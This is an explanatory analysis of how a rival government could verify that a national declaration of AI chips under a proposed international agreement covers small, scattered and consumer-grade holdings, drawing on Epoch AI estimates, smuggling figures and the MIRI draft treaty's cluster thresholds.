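# Verifying that small, scattered and consumer-grade AI chip holdings are counted in a national declaration

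## What does it mean for a declaration of AI chips to be complete?

A baseline declaration is a country's first statement, at the start of an international agreement, of the AI chips on its territory or under its control. AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, and nearly every advanced AI system depends on them. Researchers have drafted several agreements that would slow or limit AI development by controlling these chips, and a country joining one would usually start by declaring what it has. No agreement in force requires such a declaration. Anyone who wants one has to work out in advance how a rival government could check that the list of chips is complete. The rival could be fairly confident that the list covered the giant data centers, but much less confident that it covered the chips in small companies, university server rooms, office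 workstations and gaming PCs.

### Why an agreement would count chips

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by running very large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips at once, so a limit on chips in practice limits training.

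Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a full treaty text along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. They would have preferred to limit models' capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, so they limit the amount of computation used in training instead. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires supervision of runs above 10²².

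Computing power is also a better target for verification than the other ingredients of AI, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explains why. Frontier AI requires it, and outsiders can find it because it takes up space and draws power. A government can withhold chips but not algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips come in measurable units, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Some of these reasons do not apply to small holdings. Gaming cards are as measurable as other chips, but nobody can spot one from outside a house, and millions of people own them, even though few companies make them.

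### The units

The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it requires, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number it can do per second. Machines are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running continuously at that speed, one H100 would need 117 days to reach 10²² operations and about 32 years to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ in 28 hours. Real training runs take longer because chips run well below their rated speed, but the time still depends heavily on the number of chips, which is why a treaty that caps FLOP ends up counting them.

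The "16-bit" matters. The bit length of a number is how many binary digits the chip uses to store it, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure familiar from US export controls, allows for this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. For the H100:

990 × 16 = 15,840

At 8 bits the H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and multiplying that by 8 also gives 15,840. Scher and colleagues get 15,824 because they use the unrounded 16-bit speed of 989 trillion, but the difference has no practical importance.

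An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's computing speed as a multiple of the H100's. Scher and colleagues define it using TPP and 16-bit speed, while the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates of the world's chip stock often serve as the reference, compares chips at their 8-bit speed. The two methods agree only for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. For example, a chip that performs 495 trillion operations per second at either length is half an H100 by the 16-bit comparison and a quarter of one by the 8-bit comparison. A government and an inspector could therefore count the same chips honestly and reach different totals, and a verifier comparing Epoch's estimates with a national declaration has to convert one to the other's measure first.

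### What the list would contain

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country has 120 days from entry into force to give the agreement's technical body a register of every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and their interconnects, the links that carry data between chips. Inspectors can use the location to find the chips, and the type and quantity to calculate their computing power. With serial numbers, they can match a chip in a rack to a manufacturer's sales record and notice when the same chip appears at two addresses. The interconnects show which chips could work together on one job.

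After the baseline declaration, countries update the register at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and keep broken chips listed until the technical body certifies their destruction. An error in the baseline carries through every later update. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. This reduces the inspectors' work but makes verification depend heavily on the baseline.

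Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring, not their share of the world total. If some quantity of hardware is enough to train a dangerous model today, it will still be enough after the rest of the world has bought ten times as much.

Arms control has precedents for starting with a list. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and the tonnage of each, and the START I treaty of 1991 came with a classified exchange of the locations of strategic arms. But battleships and missile silos are few and large, so a rival can count most of them without entering the country.

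### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if nothing that should be on it is missing. The terms come from nuclear safeguards, where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors apply them to countries' statements about their nuclear material.

Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology version that could begin immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would go to the declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that the chips could not be removed unnoticed. Visiting a random sample of sites can be enough. If a country lists a thousand sites and one entry in twenty is false, a random sample of sixty has about a 95 percent chance of including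 at least one false entry.

Inspectors checking completeness have no comparable list to sample from, because undeclared chips could be in any suitable building in the country. If a hundred unlisted clusters are spread among a million commercial buildings, sixty random visits have a 0.6 percent chance of finding one, and a 95 percent chance would take about 30,000 visits. In practice, inspectors would use tips, electricity data and sales records to narrow the search. These can only make an omission less likely, not rule one out, and a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a count that matches the declaration.

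The literature on verification treats monitoring known chips and finding hidden ones as separate tasks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, distinguishes checking what known data centers are doing from checking that nobody has hidden data centers or large, decentralized collections of chips. Much of the field's effort has gone into monitoring known chips with sensors, on-chip security features, or re-running of declared computations. Sensors can't monitor chips that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and also found more attention to keeping monitored chips within the rules than to finding unmonitored ones.

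The undeclared remainder is whatever is missing from a baseline, and chips can be missing for different reasons. The agreement may exclude them, because any proposal with an exclusion threshold, a size below which a holding need not be declared, legally leaves some computing power off the list. The government may have overlooked them, or someone may have concealed them. A declaration can therefore be legally complete while leaving out a lot of hardware. It can also be incomplete without anyone having cheated, because few governments know what every university department and small company has in its racks. An inspector who finds an unlisted cluster of fifty chips has found an error, but it will often be unclear whether the error is also a violation, and the smaller the cluster, the less clear it will be.

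### Why small holdings are the hard case

A large data center is detectable from its power supply, its cooling plant, and the hundreds of people who build and run it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that these signs all weaken as a site shrinks, while more ordinary buildings could be mistaken for it. They conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail as the relevant amount of computing power falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones are less affected, because inspectors do both chip by chip. Their analysis uses only open research, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

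The political difficulty seems to me at least as serious as the technical one, though it gets less space in these papers.

Checking completeness is also politically difficult, because for smaller sites the verifier depends on the diligence of the government it is checking. A rival state can find the biggest sites by itself, from satellites and public records, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably do so down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, they rely on each country's own authorities, who can compel owners to report, read distributors' sales records and interview technicians while international inspectors look on. They concede that a country could deliberately undermine its own search, and they fall back on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at another party's demand.

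Scher and Thiergart doubt that small holdings are harmless, because advances in training across multiple sites could let several medium-sized facilities, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out one large run together. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that small unmonitored sites could host forbidden experiments even if they lacked the computing power for large-scale training.

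### Four kinds of holding

"Small" covers several situations, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

Small clusters of data-center chips are closest to what the treaty drafters had in mind. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a university cluster drawing about half a megawatt, which a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images failed to identify. By their rule of thumb, that is enough power for about 500 H100s, although a university cluster may well contain other processors. Such a cluster has administrators, users and a purchase history, so a government that asked the university would probably get an answer.

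Small holdings spread over many firms can add up to a large undeclared total. A medical-imaging company with a single server of eight H100s would fall below the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues and would not appear on any register. A thousand such companies would hold 8,000 H100s, all legally undeclared. A verifier would worry less about any one firm than about somebody buying up the firms' chips or linking them together.

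Workstation GPUs are professional graphics cards and desktop AI machines. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, for example, fits in a desktop computer and has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 gigabytes for an H100. Engineers, film studios and AI developers buy these cards one or a few at a time, often through ordinary computer dealers, so the cards pass through more hands between factory and user than a rack of servers does and are harder to trace.

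Consumer GPUs, the graphics cards people buy mainly for games, are the most scattered AI chips, and even a government acting in good faith could not say who owns them. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's, but only 24 gigabytes of memory.

Drafters disagree on whether the last two kinds should be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to specialized AI chips and leave consumer cards to further research. Scher and colleagues see no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they base their definition on a cluster's total computing power and memory. Under that definition, a warehouse with enough gaming cards would have to be registered, but a gaming PC in a bedroom would not.

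### What governments are doing in late 2026

Public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no government negotiating a chip declaration. The United States and China are discussing other AI issues. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States had just proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and it left chip export controls out of the offer, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the agenda consisted of shared testing methods and an alert channel, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they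 agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In his remarks afterwards, the US Treasury Secretary mentioned chips only when discussing what China may buy. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December.

The nearest thing to a registry is an American bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced chips sold abroad. The options include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress is considering the bill for its annual defense legislation, and on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for a group of chip-export measures,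 according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* applies to chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The bill would not produce a national total for any country, because it leaves out chips that stay in the United States and is meant to catch diversion to forbidden destinations. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, which gives an idea of how far paperwork can differ from the chips' actual locations.

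Lifland (November 2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The proposal covers how the largest developers use their chips, but doesn't address who else has chips.

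## How much computing power lies outside the large owners?

No public register shows who owns the world's AI chips. The usual way to estimate how many lie outside the big companies is to subtract those companies' estimated holdings from the makers' estimated total sales. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the makers had sold data-center AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. All its figures compare chips by their speed at 8 bits. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of that computing power. The other 29 percent, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to everyone else, from specialist cloud companies down to laboratories with a single server. The total excludes gaming cards, whose combined speed on paper may rival that of all the data-center chips.

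The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so makers sold roughly 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating that rate through 2026 gives sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents for the year and a total above 50 million by the end of December. The ownership figures below stop at the end of 2025 because the breakdown by owner does.

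### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue every quarter, but it does not regularly report how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing Nvidia's AI hardware revenue among chip models, partly from what executives tell investors, and then dividing each model's share by an estimated price. For the H100 and the closely related H200, it assumes a 2024 price of $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch says most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two because analysts and journalists disagree about prices.

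Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. This is good agreement for an outside estimate, but a shortfall of half a million Blackwell chips is a large error for someone looking for hidden ones. Other makers' totals are harder to estimate. In March 2026 Epoch AI (2026) cut its figure for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, after taking account of Amazon's own disclosures.

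Governments in an agreement could do much better, because they could require the makers to hand over shipping records. The makers know how many chips they shipped, but much less about who has them now.

Epoch also deliberately leaves out some hardware. It covers the main designers of AI chips and judges that all others together make up less than a tenth of the world's stock, which could still mean well over a million H100-equivalents. It counts Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-center card, as zero. It starts its Nvidia count in 2022 and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. These choices hardly affect a world total, but they matter more for small holdings, which are more likely to include cheaper and older cards. CoreWeave, now the largest of the newer AI-focused cloud companies, ended 2022 with 17,000 GPUs, a mixture of workstation cards, L40s and other lower-power chips. Epoch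 excludes that whole fleet from its estimate as negligible and assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of it during 2023. Retired cards may be resold rather than destroyed, which would add them to small holdings.

### What "Other" means

To assign chips to owners, Epoch AI begins with the biggest buyers. Nvidia has told investors that about half of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and financial analysts estimate each company's share. Epoch checks those estimates against the companies' capital spending. For xAI, the AI developer that now belongs to SpaceX, it uses the capacity of the company's Memphis data centers. For CoreWeave, it uses stock-market filings, which disclose chip numbers and electrical power. For China, it uses sales of the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls, plus Huawei's entire output. Epoch puts the remaining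 chips in a category called "Other".

Koopmanschap and Barten add these categories up. Of 20.2 million "chips", they write, Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers whom Epoch does not name, and 3.36 million to "Other". Epoch's figures for seven companies reproduce the 15.7 million almost exactly:

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents (8-bit) | Share of total |
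|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.2% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.7% |
| Chinese buyers, through official channels | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other | 3.36 | 16.6% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

The match also shows that the "chips" are H100-equivalents, not physical chips. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 actual GPUs, because many of them are newer and faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's purchases of the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, at about 1.5 million, worth only 224,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector walking through a building counts physical chips, so a million missing H100-equivalents could mean looking for 600,000 modern chips or nearly 7 million H20s.

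Epoch gives no breakdown of "Other", for reasons that would also make the task hard for a government. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through distributors and server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn. These middlemen are generally the large, unnamed customers in its regulatory filings. Nvidia estimates sales to the buyers behind them from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Analysts concentrate on the few buyers big enough to matter to investors. A university that buys four servers from a dealer may appear only in the dealer's books.

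"Other" is also a remainder, so a mistake in any other row carries over into it. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated both "Other" and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

### How much is really untraced?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the seven companies to be traceable, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They don't derive it step by step, but Epoch's figures allow a partial check.

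The "Other" category contains 3.36 million H100-equivalents. Tesla says it has 120,000 for training. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined, so those fifteen hold at most about 850,000. Subtracting Tesla's holdings and those of the fifteen companies leaves about 2.4 million. Epoch's central estimate for chips smuggled into China is 660,000, and nearly all of them must be in "Other" because Epoch assumes that none were sold to the biggest customers and then diverted. Subtracting these as well leaves about 1.7 million.

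Part of this is easy to find, including large computers at national laboratories and many of the projects Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which companies mostly own but foreign governments promote. Those governments know where the data centers are. Sovereign AI made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, although it overlaps heavily with the smaller cloud companies. A million is therefore a reasonable guess for what would remain after a serious search of open sources, but every figure behind that guess is uncertain, and two million would not be surprising.

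The million is the amount of computing power that outsiders can't assign to an owner from public documents. It isn't a count of hidden chips, since the owners know what they have, and so do their suppliers, their insurers and probably their tax offices. It is also a generous upper limit on the size of one secret cluster, because one actor would have to hold all of it. A verifier worried about small holdings has to consider the opposite case, in which many owners each hold a little. In eight-chip H100 servers, 1.7 million H100-equivalents would fill more than 200,000 machines.

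The split of that quantity among universities, ordinary companies and small cloud firms is unknown. Epoch AI expects the owners to include the newer AI cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens; sovereign projects; businesses that buy their own chips for control or privacy; and scientific institutions. It thinks the new cloud companies may own the majority, but gives no number for any kind of owner. If that is right, most of the untraced computing power belongs to firms that rent out chips, and these firms must be visible enough for customers to find them.

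Chinese holdings are less well documented. Epoch groups all Chinese buyers in one row and has left breaking them down for future work, so its data can't distinguish an internet giant from a provincial data center. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's separate data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. A rival checking a Chinese declaration would start with a rough national total and very little information about how it divides among owners.

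### Owned where, and installed when?

Knowing who owns a chip does not show which country it is in. The five big companies have data centers abroad, so a Microsoft chip might be in Virginia or Sweden. A declaration that covers chips on a country's territory needs their location, while one that also covers chips under its control needs both location and owner. Epoch AI notes that the ownership data does not cover location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue of very large data centers, which does give locations, accounts for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. Epoch has since added an explorer based on chip imports. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it shows that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. These shares help a verifier judge whether a national total is plausible, but not decide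 which buildings to visit.

The count also depends on the date. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server builder, and the chips may take months to reach a data center and start work. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running. The other 4 to 8 million, more than the whole of "Other", had left the chip makers but were still in workshops, warehouses, trucks and unfinished data centers. Nvidia held a further $21 billion of unsold inventory, which the ownership totals omit. If a country declares only working clusters, it will miss all of these chips even if everyone reports honestly, and they will later turn up in places the baseline does not list. The simplest remedy is to have chip makers and server builders declare their stock and undelivered orders on the same day as owners declare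 their clusters.

The five companies' share of computing power rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the total grew so fast that the amount outside them grew too. The trend toward concentration may be turning, since Nvidia told investors that its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the five.

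### Smuggled chips

Epoch's "China" row contains only official purchases. Since April 30, 2026, Epoch has offered smuggled chips as a separate category, which users have to switch on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 466,000 physical chips, in line with the more than 450,000 that Tavenner cites. At the middle estimate, roughly a third of China's AI computing power arrived in breach of US export controls.

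Epoch estimates this number in two ways. The first starts with the export cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts this total for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected cases. The scaling relies on a guess that about a quarter of the diversion has been detected, though Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. This gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers that reporters have found in China by the number of chips each seems to handle, which gives about 700,000. The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on press investigations and include some of the same chips.

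Many of these smuggled chips were sold in small lots. In 2024 a New York Times reporter found nearly a hundred shops claiming to sell them, and one seller described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Wall Street Journal found that many sellers had only dozens. Large operations dominate the known cases, and one US indictment concerns servers that Epoch estimates are equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. But some buyers will hold smuggled chips in clusters of a few hundred or fewer, the sizes for which there is the least other evidence.

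Selling smuggled chips inside China is not illegal, so a Chinese owner need not hide them from the Chinese government. The government might still hesitate to list them for an American inspector, since the serial numbers would help US investigators work out how the chips got there. Unless the agreement promises not to punish past smuggling, China has a reason to leave as much as a third of its stock out of the baseline.

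### The stock of gaming cards

Epoch leaves gaming cards out of its totals because they suit large AI jobs less well and because close to 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data centers. But revenue is a poor guide to computing power, since gaming cards provide more speed per dollar on paper. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card, went on sale at $299 and has about 6 percent of an H100's speed. Its price per H100-equivalent is therefore about $5,000, about a fifth of the roughly $25,000 price of an actual H100.

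The best-known count of sales comes from Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, which estimates that suppliers shipped 12.5 million graphics boards in the second quarter of 2026. Outsiders can't rework the estimate because the firm sells the detail to subscribers. The figure covers boards shipped, not boards in use, and leaves out gaming laptops, whose graphics chips are built in.

Turning shipments into a stock of computing power takes three more numbers: how many boards suppliers shipped in earlier quarters, how long owners keep them, and how fast the average board is. Nvidia's published speeds help with the last, but they need adjusting. Nvidia advertises the RTX 4060 at 242 trillion operations per second, assuming the chip can skip half of the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zeros. Without that assumption, its 8-bit speed is about 121 trillion, or 0.06 of an H100's 1,980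 trillion. The advertised figures for the newest RTX 50 series assume the same skipping and also use 4-bit numbers, so they must be divided by four. On the same 8-bit basis, an RTX 3060 is about 0.05 of an H100, an RTX 4070 about 0.12, and an RTX 4090 about 0.33. The fractions are the same at 16 bits.

The nearest thing to a census of which graphics cards people own is the monthly hardware survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. In 2024 and 2025, mid-range models such as the RTX 3060 and 4060 were among the most common, and roughly 1% of surveyed machines had an RTX 4090. The survey is voluntary and reaches only Steam users, so it probably misses many fast cards bought for work. The high case below therefore assumes more fast cards.

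| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Boards shipped per quarter, on average | 8 million | 12.5 million |
| Time a board stays in use | 4 years | 6 years |
| Boards in use | 128 million | 300 million |
| Mix of boards | 20% too old or basic to count, 70% like the RTX 3060, 10% like the RTX 4070 | 70% like the RTX 4060, 25% like the RTX 4070, 5% like the RTX 4090 |
| Average speed, in H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 0.047 | 0.089 |
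| Total, in H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 6 million | 27 million |

In the low case, sales in earlier years ran well below the 2026 level and owners replace their boards fairly quickly. In the high case, suppliers shipped at the 2026 rate for six years and every one of those boards still works, which is surely too generous. Neither case includes laptops. Every 100 million gaming laptops as fast as an RTX 3060 would add 5 million to the total.

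Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check that doesn't depend on counting boards. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the company took $115.3 billion from data centers, and Epoch puts the data-center share of revenue in 2024 at about 88 percent. That leaves nearly $16 billion for everything else. At $5,000 per H100-equivalent, that sum would buy about 3 million H100-equivalents of gaming cards in a year, or 12 to 13 million over four years. This estimate is too high in one respect, because some of the money came from car chips and from workstation cards, which cost more for the same speed. It is too low in another, because Nvidia sells chips to board makers for less than the shop price of a finished card, so each dollar of its revenue represents more computing power than the calculation assumes. The result falls between the two cases, and about 10 to 15 million H100-equivalents seems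 the most likely size of the stock.

Even the low case is bigger than everything that Epoch can't assign to a named company, China included. The high case is bigger than all the data-center AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If data-center sales have kept growing as before, the gaming stock now equals between an eighth and a half of the data-center total. That fraction will shrink each year that data-center sales outpace gaming sales.

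Rated speed also overstates what these cards can do. An RTX 4060 has 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of an H100's, and gaming cards rely on home internet connections instead of the fast links inside a data center, which limits what pooled cards could train. Matching a million H100-equivalents would take 3 million RTX 4090s or about 16 million RTX 4060s, and most owners of these cards have only one.

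## Where have proposals drawn the line below which chips go undeclared?

Most proposals for controlling AI through chips don't set a size below which a holding is exempt from the agreement. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three set a hardware threshold. Four others focus on verification methods and leave the number to negotiators, and one caps the size of training runs but sets no limit on chips. The three thresholds are 16, about 100 and about 1,000 H100-equivalents, converted at 16-bit precision.

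A verifier's work depends heavily on which of these thresholds an agreement adopts. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost around $30 million, a purchase that is hard to overlook. Sixteen cost about $500,000, which a university department or a startup might spend out of one grant or funding round.

### What a line has to specify

Drafters must first decide which chips count. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of US export controls, which classify a chip by its total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether its maker markets it for data centers. US officials have already had to revise those criteria, which Scher and Thiergart see as a sign that AI chips are hard to define while products keep changing. In their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and colleagues instead base the decision on total computing power. They include any chip that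 people can effectively repurpose for AI, if it was made with a process at least as advanced as the 28-nanometer generation, which dates from about 2011.

A threshold can apply to single chips, to clusters or to everything one owner holds. US export controls apply to single chips, so a chip's status is fixed when it leaves the factory. But a declaration on that basis would cover anyone who owns one fast chip and leave out slower chips, however many someone owned. A threshold for clusters reflects what the chips can do together and leaves out people who own one or two. But a holding can cross it when the owner buys another server or installs a faster cable. Counting by owner would include a company with one eight-chip server in each of fifty offices, or 400 H100s in all. The MIRI draft leaves that company out unless its machines are linked or working together, because its definition ignores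 ownership.

The size of a group of chips can be measured by its speed, which determines how long a computation takes, or by its memory, which limits how large a model the chips can hold.

The right threshold also depends on which use of AI the parties fear. Scher and Thiergart decline to propose a number, partly for this reason. A personal laptop can run a small trained model, so if small models became dangerous, a threshold set to stop large training runs would be far too high.

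### How the MIRI draft defines a cluster

The MIRI draft would require registration of any "covered chip cluster", defined as a set of AI chips whose combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP.

Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or they are networked to work on a job together. The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and a single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The draft is unclear about clusters of exactly 16 H100s, such as two eight-chip servers, because its definition covers clusters "greater than" 16 while its article on declarations describes the exempt ones as having "less than" 16. Two such servers are a common purchase, so a final text would have to settle the point. The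 question rarely arises with newer hardware, since one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s and exceeds the line alone.

Inspectors can check location most easily, because they only have to count the chips in a building. The draft doesn't define "co-located", though its example implies the same building. Twenty servers in a shared data center would form a covered cluster even if each belonged to a different customer. This helps the verifier, because the building's operator knows its tenants and could report them all. The same wording could have absurd results elsewhere, such as covering an internet café with fifty PCs, each containing an RTX 4090, if gaming cards counted as AI chips.

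Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because connections outside data centers are slower than that, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. But the draft adds up the connections between machines. Sixty computers on a campus network, each with an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second, would exceed the limit and count as one cluster even if they were in different buildings.

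The third condition, working together, depends on what the machines are doing, so an inspector who finds a single server in an office can't tell from the hardware whether it is part of a larger job running elsewhere.

The draft also forbids owners to split a covered cluster to escape the definition, to combine exempt holdings into a larger one, or to rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. To enforce the rule against splitting, inspectors would need records of what the owner had before the agreement, because a cluster already divided by then would look like several lawful small ones.

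Owners of clusters above the line would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities, and covered clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of such sites. The owners would keep their property and use it remotely, as cloud customers do. A university with three H100 servers would have to move them out of its machine room, which gives it much more reason to object than a form would. An agreement could set separate thresholds, for example by requiring registration above 16 H100-equivalents and relocation only above some higher number.

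### Why 16?

Scher and colleagues derive the number mainly from the draft's training limits of 10²² operations for supervision and 10²⁴ for the ban. They assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers and achieve half their rated speed:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Both times would double with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, because the chips would do half as many operations per second and the draft counts every operation in full, however short the numbers.

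Owners of unregistered chips could therefore reach the supervised range with a week's training, but would find it impractical to reach the banned range. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with about 10²² operations have so far been harmless. The line is much less effective at enforcing the draft's ban on training existing models with more than 10²³ further operations, which 16 H100s would reach in 73 days. To enforce that ban, or to oversee training on unregistered chips anywhere in the supervised range, a verifier would have to rely on owners' honesty or on tips about small holdings.

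The threshold is also high enough to leave hobbyists alone, since very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that a few old games consoles would not reach it.

A lower line is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be possibly quite difficult. This partly explains why they set the line no lower than 16 chips, but 16 is already below the size they are confident of finding. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". It adds that MIRI gave little weight to ease of monitoring when it chose its training limits.

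Scher and colleagues mention that the line might still fall from 16 to 8. A note to an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, explains that 16 is twice the limit described as clearly safe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If waiting would create a security risk, the draft lets the head of the agreement's technical body move the line immediately for thirty days, after which the governing council, initially the United States and China, must approve the change. A sudden reduction could turn thousands of lawful holdings into undeclared clusters overnight, so any reduction would need its own reporting deadline.

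### Chips below the line

Scher and colleagues recognize that private citizens could assemble a covered cluster from chips that are individually exempt. Their draft requires governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when new clusters form. It isn't clear whether that threshold applies to each chip or to the total purchase. If it applies to each chip, governments would not have to monitor sales of the H100 itself.

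One proposal exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents and rejects formal registration of all the chips in them. It assumes that few loose chips will remain unaccounted for once countries have cataloged their clusters, and it relies on protected whistleblowers to report new clusters. The assumption about loose chips is a guess. If only a tenth of the roughly one million H100-equivalents without a traceable owner were in groups of 16 or fewer, they would be enough to build over 6,000 clusters of the maximum exempt size.

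### The memory limit added in 2026

In April 2026 a colleague of the drafters reported a weakness in the definition. The condition about working together already made joint training by scattered machines illegal, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that the owner of one small group of chips could deny any link to the others. Simulations based on published experiments indicated that clusters below the speed line could together exceed the training limit.

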